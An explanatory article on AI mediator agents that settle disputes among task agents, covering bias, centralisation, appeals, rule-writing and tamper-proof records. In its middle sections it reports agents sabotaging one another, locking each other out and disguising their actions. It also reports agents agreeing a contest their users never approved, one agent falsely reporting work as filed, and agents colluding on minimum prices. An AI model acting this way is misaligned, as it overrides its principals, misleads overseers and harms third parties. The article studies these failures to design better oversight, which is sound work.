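# Mediator agents that settle disputes among AI agents: bias, centralisation and appeal to human review

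## What a mediator agent does and where the risks lie

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools over many steps. Agents that share a system can come into conflict, for example when two try to use the same machine, two report opposite results, or one refuses to pay another. The operator, whoever runs the system, appoints a mediator agent with the power to settle these disputes. The mediator agent's decision is called a ruling. The agents that do the ordinary work, and can become parties to a dispute, are called task agents. Each task agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money or data is at stake.

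### One dispute in an agent market

In a hypothetical online market, AI agents buy and sell small jobs, such as cleaning a spreadsheet or translating a batch of product pages. The buyer's agent pays into escrow, an account that the market controls until the buyer accepts the work. If the market has 1,000 disputes a day and its mediator agent decides 80% of them correctly, the mediator makes 200 wrong rulings a day.

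For example, a buyer agent might order Spanish translations of 400 product pages for $40, then complain that 60 pages of the delivered file are still in English and ask for its money back. The seller agent might reply that those pages contain only brand names and part numbers, which the order excluded from translation. The mediator agent compares the 60 pages with the wording of the order and either releases the $40 or withholds it. The market's software carries out the ruling within seconds and adds a mark to the loser's record. Quite possibly, neither principal has read the order, the file or the agents' arguments.

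Nearly every one of these steps can go wrong, and in a recorded test one did. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents served different principals. In one run, a platform agent had to rule on $428 in escrow. The buyer agent gave a tracking number and a carrier notice that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The seller agent gave a different tracking number and wrote that the destination postcode matched the order. The market's policy barred payout when the tracking numbers differed, and allowed a refund only if the seller's postcode did not match the order's. The platform agent noticed that the tracking numbers differed, but it accepted the seller agent's claim about the postcode and kept the money in escrow. It should have ruled for a refund, because the seller's own filed record had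 postcode 10001 while the order had 94110.

The platform agent applied the policy clause by clause to a fact it had not checked. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no agent in any of the runs that went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. A mediator agent that does not check such claims favours whichever party is willing to assert a convenient fact. The study catalogues kinds of failure without estimating their rates, so it does not show how often a real mediator would rule this badly.

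### Kinds of dispute, kinds of outcome

Agents can come into conflict over shared resources as well as payment for work. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. They propose that one assistant yields and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which the first can spend on requests its user cares about more. Bargaining like this can settle a conflict over resources without a mediator agent. If bargaining fails and a mediator steps in, its ruling decides who gets what and when.

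Agents can also reach conflicting findings. In a simulated security incident from the same set of runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, an analyst agent traced an attack to one machine and asked the lead agent which machine it had contained. The lead named a different one. The analyst had the evidence and objected clearly, but the lead refused to change the target, and the analyst's final record still listed the wrong machine as contained. Nobody on the team had the authority to decide which finding stood. A mediator agent with that authority would issue a finding of fact.

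Mediator agents also handle alleged misconduct. In one of the contract negotiations, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record where one should have been. If a mediator agent concludes that a task agent has lied, colluded or broken the rules, it can impose sanctions ranging from a warning to loss of access, loss of a deposit or removal. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of autonomous agents, lets registered adjudicators freeze an agent, take its stake and change its reputation score.

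One case can produce all three outcomes. In the translation dispute, the mediator must make a finding on whether the 60 pages were really just part numbers before it can allocate the $40, and a sanction may follow if the seller agent made the story up. Some outcomes are harder to undo than others. The market can return the $40, but it cannot restore a wrongly removed agent's lost week of business, and other agents may already have used a false finding in their work.

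### Mediators, arbitrators and two other roles

A lawyer would object to the name "mediator agent". UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, notes that mediation laws usually define a mediator as someone who helps the parties reach their own settlement and has no authority to impose one. FINRA, the organisation that oversees US brokerage firms, contrasts mediation with arbitration in its *Overview of Arbitration & Mediation*. An arbitrator hears the evidence and makes a final, binding decision, while in mediation the parties decide and even the exchange of information is voluntary.

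Writing on AI agents often uses "mediator" for both jobs, and also calls the agent that decides an arbiter, evaluator, judge or adjudicator. By the legal definitions, anything that can move the $40 against one party's will is an arbitrator. The difference matters because a party can ignore a mediator's bad suggestion but not an arbitrator's bad ruling. A good record in mediation is therefore limited evidence of how well an agent would arbitrate.

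An orchestrator, unlike a mediator, splits up a task and assigns the parts. When every agent works for the same company, the orchestrator can end a dispute by giving the job to another agent. It cannot do this in a market, because the buyer agent and the seller agent answer to different principals.

In game theory, a mediator plays on behalf of any player who chooses to delegate their move to it, following a rule that everyone knows beforehand. It never hears a dispute or rules on who was right. Suppose two agents share a server, and each gains by hogging it whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. The mediator's rule could be to avoid hogging if both agents delegate, and to hog on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and neither agent gains by opting out.

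### From rule-based agents to language models

Researchers studied disputes among software agents long before language models. In the 2000s they were writing formal protocols to help firms that traded through linked software settle their disputes out of court.

Some of the later work drew on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who had studied how communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere managed shared resources without privatising them or handing them to a central authority. One of her eight design principles for lasting institutions is access to fast, cheap conflict resolution. A fuller wording, reproduced in *An institutional approach to computational social creativity* (2016), covers conflicts among appropriators, the people who draw on the resource, and conflicts "between appropriators and officials". Users of an agent system therefore also need somewhere to take complaints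 about the official, which is easy to overlook.

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turned six of the eight principles into logical rules and tested them in simulation. A hundred member agents drew on a common pool. In the hardest setting, half of them were prepared to take up to 20% more than their allocation, and a few took the wrong amount by accident. A monitor agent reported offenders to a head agent. When a first offence meant expulsion, the institution expelled far more than the 50 agents inclined to cheat, because it expelled accidental offenders too. Graduated sanctions worked much better. The head agent suspended an offender for five rounds, then ten, then 15, and only then expelled it.

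Pitt and colleagues then added an appeal, in which the head agent cancelled a sanction if the monitor had not reported the sanctioned agent in the previous 30 rounds. More members stayed, and the total amount that agents drew from the pool over its lifetime rose by about 3%. However, the pool ran dry early in a very small number of trials, which had not happened with graduated sanctions alone. The head agent also sometimes misjudged on appeal whether an offence was deliberate, which affected whether the offender reformed. The result is encouraging for appeals, but in this simplified setting the monitor never misreported anyone, and the head agent that imposed a sanction also heard the appeal against it.

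Language models entered mediation as aids in disputes between people. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a chat platform for minor legal disputes. When a keyword scan detected inflammatory language, the system offered the writer a calmer version, which the writer could send, edit or ignore. It could also draft messages for a human mediator, based on the last ten messages in the conversation. An experimental feature let it step in by itself, though only with suggestions. Westermann and colleagues thought this feature might suit disputes worth too little to pay a human mediator, but they wanted considerable study of the risks before anyone deployed it.

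Many disputes can settle without a binding decision. On a Quebec consumer platform that Westermann and colleagues cite, 70% of cases settle, 45% by negotiation and 25% at the mediation stage. The other 30% do not, and an agent market that holds money in escrow needs a way to handle such cases.

Later tests of the models have gone well, but they were narrow. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) had evaluators compare messages from GPT-4o and human writers on 50 disputes written for the study, without knowing which was which. The model's messages did as well or better in 84% of cases. The comparison was weak because the human writers, who had also worked on the paper, had no mediation experience. A more important limitation is that evaluators marked the human writers down for often proposing very specific solutions or indicating who was at fault, even though a mediator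 agent has to say who is at fault.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people to play the seller in live disputes over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, and each dispute had a GPT-5 mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. Either side could walk away at the end. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novices did, but its advantage in helping the two sides find mutually beneficial deals was only marginally significant. The mediator did not pick a winner in either experiment, so neither measured whether a model picks the right one.

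Some proposals for trade between agents include binding powers. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) would let arbitration services read the negotiation history from a blockchain and issue binding decisions, with the courts as a fallback. Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers, starting with AI overseers that flag suspicious activity. Automated adjudication systems then place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gather data, so an account can be frozen before any person has looked at it. Human experts see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

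### Three risks

Rulings may be biased. In the invented market, the mediator agent gets 200 of 1,000 disputes wrong each day. If those errors fall at random, a principal who trades a lot will lose some cases it should have won and win some it should have lost. Suppose instead that 150 of the 200 errors go against sellers whose agents run on one company's model. The mediator agent is still right 80% of the time, so an operator who tracks only that number won't notice the bias. Those sellers lose money every day for a reason unrelated to their work.

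There may be no way to challenge a ruling. If the 60 untranslated pages really did hold only part numbers and the seller lost anyway, the ruling was wrong, but $40 is too little to justify going to court. The seller needs an appeal, in which a different decision-maker re-examines the ruling and can change it, or human review, in which a person can overturn it. Without either, the ruling and the mark on the seller's record both remain. The operator probably never hears about the error, because the seller, who has the most reason to report it, has no way to do so.

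Every dispute may come to depend on one decision-maker. If the mediator agent in the invented market goes down, disputes pile up at 1,000 a day and the disputed money stays frozen. Any flaw in the mediator affects every case, and a seller agent that finds a phrase that wins disputes can keep using it. The mediator also gets harder to replace each month, even if the operator never meant to give it lasting authority. After a year of deciding every dispute, it holds the past rulings, the file on every trader and the power to remove any trader.

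## Deciding whether to use a mediator agent and how much power to give it

Before an operator accepts those risks, it should look at what agents do when nobody has the power to settle their conflicts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly these conditions.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had to migrate the same backend, the server-side part of an application, out of Python. The researchers told one copy to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, could lock the others out of the shared server, and did not know at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

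Every model tested soon treated interference from the other agents as deliberate. The agents sabotaged each other's work, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were doing. Some eventually worked out that the others were following conflicting orders. They then apologised in writing, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic counted an episode as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way out. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled.

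A mediator agent may still be useful even with a 98% truce rate, because that rate measures only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others before backing down and making peace. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

The terms of the truces are a bigger worry. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages and let the winner keep the codebase. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It also reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping", or picking the measure that suited it. Rust won, and the other two agents gracefully gave up what their users had asked for.

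Those users had never agreed to a contest, and they may not have chosen their languages for speed. A company might want Go because its engineers know it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, says, "The truce succeeded, but the delegation failed". It adds that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents the access that made sabotage possible, so the 98% is no guide to how real conflicts end.

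A mediator agent with control over access could have stopped the sabotage early. Somebody would still have had to ask the three users which language was right, because nobody could tell that from the code.

An operator can prevent a conflict with fixed rules, let the agents negotiate, appoint a mediator agent or send the dispute straight to a person. A busy system will probably need all four, for different disputes.

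### Preventing the conflict

A lock is enough to settle many conflicts over resources without a mediator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a large program together with no agent in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to pick another.

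This worked well while the program was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. It broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was in effect one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this without a mediator by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, which left each agent with different files and so different bugs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) likewise treats locking, versioning and partitioning (giving each agent its own part) as known engineering fixes for agents that write to the same place at once.

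Fixed rules are easy to run and predictable, but they can be wasteful. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) gives an example of two robots that both want to reach point G. Robot 1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from the alternative, H. Robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A rule that favours the lowest-numbered robot gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 has to take 8 steps to H. If robot 2 gets G instead, both robots arrive within 5 steps.

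In the experiment, each robot's agent saw the same distances and, without talking to the others, named the robot that should get the contested goal. If the agents disagreed, they tried once more, and if they disagreed again, the software picked a winner at random. Across 8,511 conflicts, agents using five of the seven models agreed on the first try more than 90% of the time. The rates for all seven ranged from 60.6% to 99.0%. With every model, teams finished sooner on average than under the lowest-number rule.

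So without a mediator or negotiation, agents can sometimes do better than a fixed rule. But these agents were copies of one model and shared the aim of getting the whole team to its goals quickly. A buyer agent and a seller agent competing for the same $40 share no such aim, and each would presumably name itself.

Prevention suits conflicts that the operator can foresee and describe in terms that software can check. In the agent market, a lock can stop two sellers from taking the same job. The translation dispute might never have started if the order form had listed the part numbers that should stay in English. But once the parties disagree about what is in the file, somebody has to read it.

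### Letting the agents negotiate

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiation, a mediator agent and a fixed procedure on the same conflict. The experiment simulated a power grid with diesel generators and batteries. A cost agent's goal was to run the generators and drain the batteries when grid electricity was expensive, while a resilience agent's goal was to save the diesel and charge the batteries. Both agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and each method got 20 trials.

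In the negotiation, the two agents traded offers directly. The mediator agent collected their offers and proposed compromises, giving more weight to an agent that had been flexible. The fixed procedure did much the same by formula. Each new compromise was a weighted average of the current offers. An agent's weight was its opening offer's distance from the last compromise divided by its current offer's distance from that compromise, so an agent that had halved its distance had twice the weight of one that had not moved.

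Poudel and colleagues scored the results from 0, the worst possible outcome for an agent, to 1, the best.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Splitting the difference between opening offers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Negotiation beat the fixed procedure for both sides. Compared with negotiation, the mediator agent did slightly better for the resilience agent and much worse for the cost agent. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer but less efficient. These averages don't clearly show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the two sides is 0.12 with the mediator and 0.07 with negotiation. Individual deals could still have been fairer with the mediator, because the negotiated deals varied a lot and lopsided deals in opposite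 directions cancel out in an average. The results cover only one conflict, at one hour of the day, on one simulated grid.

Negotiation may also be quicker. In one randomly chosen trial of each method, the negotiating agents agreed after five rounds and the mediated agents after nine. Under the fixed procedure, the agents did not agree within the ten-round limit because the resilience agent would not accept draining the batteries. When the limit is reached without agreement, the procedure imposes its last weighted average.

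Negotiation works best when both sides can gain from a deal and each agent knows what its principal is willing to give up. In the translation dispute, the seller agent could offer to redo the 60 pages or refund $6, the price of those pages. The buyer agent might well accept if its principal has allowed partial refunds. The agents in the language contest had no such permission.

The operator also has to consider who else the deal affects. When Anthropic had agents sell identical goods and gave them a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. An agent market should let a buyer and a seller bargain over a refund, but it should not give sellers a private channel for discussing prices with each other.

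### Sending the dispute straight to a person

A dispute should go to a person when the answer depends on what the principals want and they have not said. In the three-language conflict, which is the clearest case, a mediator agent could only have guessed what the users wanted. A quick message to them would have been better than the four hours of sabotage.

For ordinary disputes, the choice depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person costs $30 an hour, takes ten minutes per dispute and decides 90% of cases correctly. The mediator agent in the invented market decides 80% correctly and costs almost nothing to run. Using the person then costs $5 per dispute and cuts the chance of a wrong ruling by ten percentage points. This is worth paying for when more than $50 is at stake, since a tenth of $50 is $5. The $40 translation dispute would go to the mediator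 agent and a $400 dispute to a person.

More generally, the threshold is the cost of a person's time divided by the difference between the mediator's error rate and the person's. An operator can recalculate it whenever the mediator agent improves. If the mediator were right 88% of the time, the threshold would rise to $250.

This calculation counts only the disputed sum. A false finding of fraud can cost a seller far more than the job was worth, so a person should review any fraud accusation, even over a $4 job. Having people review every dispute is unrealistic, because at ten minutes each, the invented market's 1,000 disputes would take about 167 hours of work every day.

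### The case for a single arbiter

Mediator agents are best suited to the many remaining disputes that no rule covers, where neither side will give way and the stakes are too low to involve a person.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a mediator agent, which it calls an arbiter, to customers who build systems of agents. According to its *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, agents that only coordinate with each other end up in deadlocks as the system grows. For example, one agent might hold a database while it waits for a file, while another holds the file and waits for the database. An arbiter can order one of them to release what it holds. It can also apply the same rules to every agent, whereas agents with their own conflict rules will settle similar disputes differently.

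The arbiter takes no part in ordinary work. An agent that needs a ruling sends a request to a message queue, which activates the arbiter. The arbiter applies the operator's policies and publishes its decision to the agents involved. The operator keeps the policies in a separate store, so it can correct a bad policy without reinstalling the arbiter. AWS warns against sending every interaction through the arbiter because that would slow the whole system.

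AWS suggests three types of policy:

- **Priority order**, for conflicts over resources. A payroll run might go ahead of a weekly report.
- **Confidence scores**, for agents that have reached conflicting decisions. The arbiter can favour the decision with the higher score.
- **Rollback instructions**, for actions that broke a constraint. The arbiter has the agent undo what it did.

Confidence scores are the most worrying of these in a market. An agent working inside one company has little reason to exaggerate how sure it is, but a seller agent with $40 at stake has a strong reason to. If the scores come from the agents, the arbiter will reward them for overstating their confidence. Priority orders and rollbacks transfer better to a market because the operator can define them without asking the parties.

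AWS also tells operators to track how often conflicts happen, how long rulings take and which pairs of agents clash most. Redesigning how the agents work together helps most for those pairs. This is good advice for any mediator agent. If half its cases come from one vague line in the order form, the operator should fix the form.

Conflicts that the arbiter cannot resolve go to a person, through a notification or a support ticket. This differs from an appeal because only the arbiter's failure to decide triggers it, so a confident but wrong ruling never reaches a person. If the arbiter wrongly decides that the 60 pages needed translating, the system treats the conflict as resolved, and the pattern gives the seller no way to open a ticket.

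AWS gives no measurements of how well the pattern works. Anthropic used an arbiter agent with a narrower job in a search for security flaws. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. The arbiter then decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. With Mythos Preview, this team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately in assigned locations found 21.

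Those numbers overstate the team's advantage. The team processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had to look. Within the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. More importantly for deciding whether to use an arbiter, Anthropic does not report how often the arbiter was right. The job does suit an arbiter, because someone can check a ruling by trying to reproduce the reported flaw.

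### When a few fixed checks are enough

An arbiter can be a rule-based system instead of a language model. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes one called AURA, built for mobile networks and tested on a single simulated cell.

Two simple agents shared control of the cell's radio capacity, and neither had any information about the other. A service agent protected response times for one group of users by raising that group's quota. An energy agent cut the total capacity whenever some of it sat idle. Each time the service agent created some headroom, the energy agent removed it as waste, response times got worse, and the service agent raised the quota again.

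AURA let a change through only if it passed three checks:

- The quotas had to fit within the total capacity, and the protected group had to keep its minimum.
- Nobody could have changed the same setting in the previous eight seconds.
- The change had to be big enough to matter.

If two proposals conflicted, restoring the promised service came first and saving energy came last. When AURA rejected a proposal, it sent the agent the reason.

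The eight-second wait is useful because a change took about seven seconds to show up in the agents' measurements. Without the wait, an agent would keep correcting a problem it had already fixed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prove that, with a long enough wait, the system settles into a workable state, though not necessarily the best one.

Over five runs, AURA rejected 548 proposals. Of these, 537 failed the first check, and the other 11 came too soon after an earlier change. Average swings in total capacity fell from 8.4 units to 0.4. The other group of users got less than its promised data rate in 40% of measurements when both agents ran freely, and in 0.3% with AURA.

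The protected group got worse service in exchange for some of that stability. Its response times missed their target in 92.9% of measurements under AURA, compared with 84.5% when the agents ran freely. The simulated radio was so noisy that every set-up did badly, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang could not fully explain the difference.

The comparison with no agents at all is less favourable to AURA. With fixed quotas, the protected group missed its target in 82.8% of measurements and the other group in only 0.6%. An operator who cared only about service would have done better to switch both agents off. AURA did use less total capacity, settling at about 44 units where the fixed set-up used 48.

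Still, the 98% figure is useful to anyone designing a mediator, because almost every rejection depended on whether some quotas added up to more than the capacity, and an agent can't change a sum by arguing. In the $428 escrow case from the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a line of code could likewise have compared the two postcodes.

An operator should therefore run checks like these first and give the mediator agent only the disputes they don't settle. The checks have limits, because AURA relies on each agent to describe the effect of its change correctly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing these descriptions with the actual effects and isolating agents whose descriptions are false.

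### What a central agent does to errors

Research on agent teams gives some indirect evidence about giving one agent a central role. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In centralised teams, an orchestrator checked the other agents' work before combining it. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other. In a third set of teams, the agents worked without communicating.

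The figures for error growth (17.2-fold in the independent teams, 7.8-fold in the decentralised ones and 4.4-fold in the centralised ones) are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures created. Counting wrong answers is a more direct measure, and by that count teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent. The larger figures are therefore weaker evidence for a central authority than they appear.

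Centralised teams completed 46.3% of tasks, about the same as decentralised teams (47.7%) and single agents (46.6%). Kim and colleagues also found that error growth did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams. Centralised teams had a modest advantage in coordination failures, at 1.8% against 3.2%.

However, an error by the central agent can spread to the whole team. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in teams built around a central agent and measured how far it spread. The claim reached every agent when it started with the central agent, compared with 9.7% of agents in one software framework and 15.9% in another when it started with an ordinary worker.

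A central agent can therefore contain other agents' mistakes while spreading its own very efficiently. The central agents in these experiments managed work and did not rule on disputes, so the numbers don't apply directly to mediators, but a mediator could plausibly spread its mistakes in the same way. If it wrongly finds that a seller faked its work, the finding goes on the seller's record, and every buyer agent that checks the record will rely on it.

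### How much power to grant

Telling agents who is in charge does not give anyone power by itself. When Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a game, naming one agent CEO and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes this to a lack of real controls, since the CEO could not cancel work or manage budgets. A mediator agent in a market has power because the market's software moves money when the mediator rules. The operator can therefore limit that power in the software, where no agent can get around the limit by arguing.

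The options form a rough scale, shown here for the translation dispute.

| Power | What the mediator agent can do | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Suggest a $6 refund | Little, because either side can refuse |
| Decide reversibly | Award the $40 but keep it in escrow for a week | A week's delay, if somebody catches the mistake |
| Decide finally | Pay out the $40 at once | $40 for the wrong party |
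| Sanction | Mark, suspend or remove the seller agent | Possibly the seller's business |

Most of the encouraging evidence about language models as mediators comes from the top row. Poudel and colleagues' mediator agent and the models in earlier tests on human disputes could only propose compromises. AURA belongs in the second row because a later proposal can change any quota it has approved. It is also the only arbiter here with a proof, which covers arithmetic checks but not judgements about evidence.

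A reversible ruling becomes permanent unless someone reviews it before the week is up. It can also do permanent damage in the meantime. A trader with thousands of dollars in escrow might run out of money while waiting, even if it later gets everything back. The operator should cap both the amount and the length of a hold.

Final decisions make sense for small sums where the evidence is easy to check. A mild sanction, such as a warning, can matter less than losing a large payment, but sanctions are dangerous because they build up. In the invented market, where the mediator agent is right 80% of the time, a seller that deserves to win every dispute will lose one in five. If each loss adds a mark to its record and three marks mean removal, the market will remove it after 15 disputes on average.

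Losing a dispute should not lead automatically to a penalty. The mediator agent can decide who gets a disputed $40, and the operator can require a separate finding, with its own evidence, that the seller did something wrong before imposing a penalty. A new mediator agent should start by advising, then make reversible rulings on small sums once its advice has proved reliable. The role should not include the power to remove a trader.

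## Writing the rules of decision and keeping a record

Restricting a mediator agent's power limits the damage it can do, but the parties still need to see the rules it will use to decide. With those rules, a buyer agent can write a clearer order and a seller agent can drop a hopeless case. A reviewer also needs the rules to judge whether a ruling is wrong.

### What the rules have to settle

One detailed model is the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*; Stone, 2026), a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The draft has a single author and no official standing.

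Stone observes that a log can prove what an agent did without proving that its principal wanted it. Software can therefore settle whether a signature is valid or whether an agent's authority had expired. Arbitrators have to settle whether the work was good enough, using acceptance criteria attached to the order in advance. These can include a text pattern that the output must match, a required file structure or a small test program. The order can also flag a point for human review.

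Most orders will probably have gaps. Stone reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, depend on an ambiguous specification, but gives no details of the data. The draft gives two estimates of the chance that a typical order contains adequate checks, 25% and 35–45%. Both came from AI agents that Stone used to brainstorm the design, so they are little more than guesses.

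The operator needs rules for whatever the checks miss. Two of these rules matter most when the evidence is poor. The burden of proof determines which party must prove a fact, and the standard of proof determines how sure the mediator agent must be before it accepts that fact. A short rule set for the invented market might look like this:

1. Following the written order comes first, paying fairly for usable work comes second, and speed comes last.
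2. The buyer must prove a defect. A seller that relies on an exception in the order must prove that the exception applies.
3. In a dispute about money, a party proves a fact by showing that it is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses. Fraud requires clear proof, and a person decides it.
4. The mediator agent may use the order, the delivered file, the market's logs and messages sent before delivery. An agent's statement of fact counts only if one of these supports it.
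5. The remedies are 24 hours to redo the work, a refund for the defective part, or a full refund if the rest is useless without that part.
6. If neither the order nor these rules answer a question, the party that wrote the order loses on that point. The mediator agent reports the gap to the operator.

### Applying the rules to a defective delivery

Suppose the mediator agent in the translation dispute finds that 45 of the 60 disputed pages contain only part numbers and well-known brand names, which the order excluded, while 12 contain ordinary English sentences. The other three contain the phrase "Quick-Fit Wall Bracket", which could be a brand name or a description.

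The buyer has proved that all 60 pages contain English. The seller then has to prove that the exception applies (rule 2). It succeeds on 45 pages and fails on 12. On the other three the evidence is evenly balanced, so the seller loses those as well (rule 3).

The buyer also complains that the translation uses Latin American Spanish, although the buyer's customers are in Spain. The order specified only "Spanish", and the rules don't mention dialects. Under rule 6, the buyer loses this point because it wrote the order.

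That leaves 15 defective pages out of 400, worth $1.50 of the $40 price. The buyer ordered translated pages, and under rule 1 following the order comes before speed. The seller therefore gets 24 hours to translate the 15 pages, even though an immediate refund would be quicker. If the seller misses the deadline, the market refunds $1.50 to the buyer and pays the seller the other $38.50.

Rule 6 is hard on buyers, but it gives them a reason to write clear orders. Stone's worked example favours the buyer instead. A business's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, when the business wanted Portland, Oregon. The order named only "Portland" and contained no checks. The imagined panel gives the business $175 back and leaves $75 for the hotel's side. This seems unfair to the hotel, which supplied the room the agent booked. The draft also gives no basis for choosing a 70/30 split over 50/50,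 so another panel could easily choose differently.

Stone tries to make rulings consistent by requiring arbitrators to look up earlier rulings on similar orders and either follow them or explain why the new case differs. This would help, but arbitrators would also repeat any early mistake.

The rules also have to cover missed deadlines. In Stone's sample criteria, the seller gets paid if the buyer raises no complaint within 72 hours. If the arbitrators miss their own deadline, Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing new ones, so that nobody can win by overloading the panel. But the draft's table of settings lists a refund to the buyer as the default. An operator who borrows from the draft should follow the recommendation instead of the table.

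Changes to the market's rules should apply only to later orders, as Stone requires for the arbitration terms that a principal signs.

### What a ruling should record

Suppose the seller wants to appeal but has only the result, "15 pages defective". The seller can't tell whether the mediator agent misread a page, overlooked evidence or applied the wrong rule. The reviewer would have to decide the whole case again or accept the ruling without checking it. A useful record would contain at least the following.

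| Item | Entry for the translation dispute |
|---|---|
| Parties | Both agents and their principals |
| Evidence | The order, the file and all messages, including any that the mediator agent rejected |
| Findings | 45 pages exempt, 12 in English, 3 unclear |
| Rules applied | Rules 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, in the version in force when the buyer ordered |
| Reasons | Why each group of pages passed or failed |
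| Remedy | 24 hours to redo 15 pages, otherwise a $1.50 refund |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, full instructions and settings |

With this record, the seller can limit its appeal to the three unclear pages and point to a message in the file showing that Quick-Fit is a trademark.

The last row matters because operators change their prompts and AI companies update their models. If an operator discovers that one version of the prompt made the mediator agent ignore attachments, it can find every ruling made with that version. Stone's ruling record holds the verdict, the arbitrator's identity and credentials, the time, and a hash of the reasons, but it has no field for the prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The hash can prove that nobody has edited the reasons, but only if somebody has kept them.

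A ruling should also give every independent ground for the result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. That was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

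Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. When several rules applied, the leading commercial models passed 92–99% of the time and small open models 23–70%. When a decision had four or more independent reasons, even the leading models averaged 84%. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule raised the scores of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, so an operator should put such a sentence in the mediator agent's instructions.

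The test also suggests how to audit rulings. When Arunkumar V asked other models whether an explanation's reasons were correct, they gave high marks to 84–89% of the explanations, including many that failed. Asking whether acting on the explanation would work was a much better check, at least with a strong model, and GPT-6 Luna rated a working explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time. In all of these tests, ordinary software had made the decision and the model only explained it. A model that explains its own ruling has further problems.

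### Protecting the record from tampering

An operator that keeps the records can also edit them. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that makes such edits hard to hide. Each agent signs a record of its prompts, responses, tool calls and results with a private key, so nobody else can forge the record.

The system collects 128 records, checks their signatures and combines the records in a Merkle tree. It computes a hash of each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 128 hashes into 64. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Changing even a comma in any record would change the root. The system stores the root on a blockchain that only approved organisations can join, and keeps the records in an ordinary database.

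Anyone can later prove that a record belonged to the batch by supplying the record and seven other hashes. The first is the hash of the record it was paired with, the next is the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree. If combining the record's own hash with these seven in order gives the stored root, the record is genuine. Seven hashes are enough because halving 128 seven times gives one. The proof does not reveal the other 127 records.

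In a dispute, software retrieves the relevant records, verifies them with Merkle proofs and checks them for rule violations, such as an agent using a tool without permission or contradicting a tool's output. This happens off-chain, on ordinary servers. The software then sends the blockchain a signed result containing the proof, a code for the violation and a penalty. A program on the blockchain checks the submission and carries out the penalty, for example by removing the agent's permissions.

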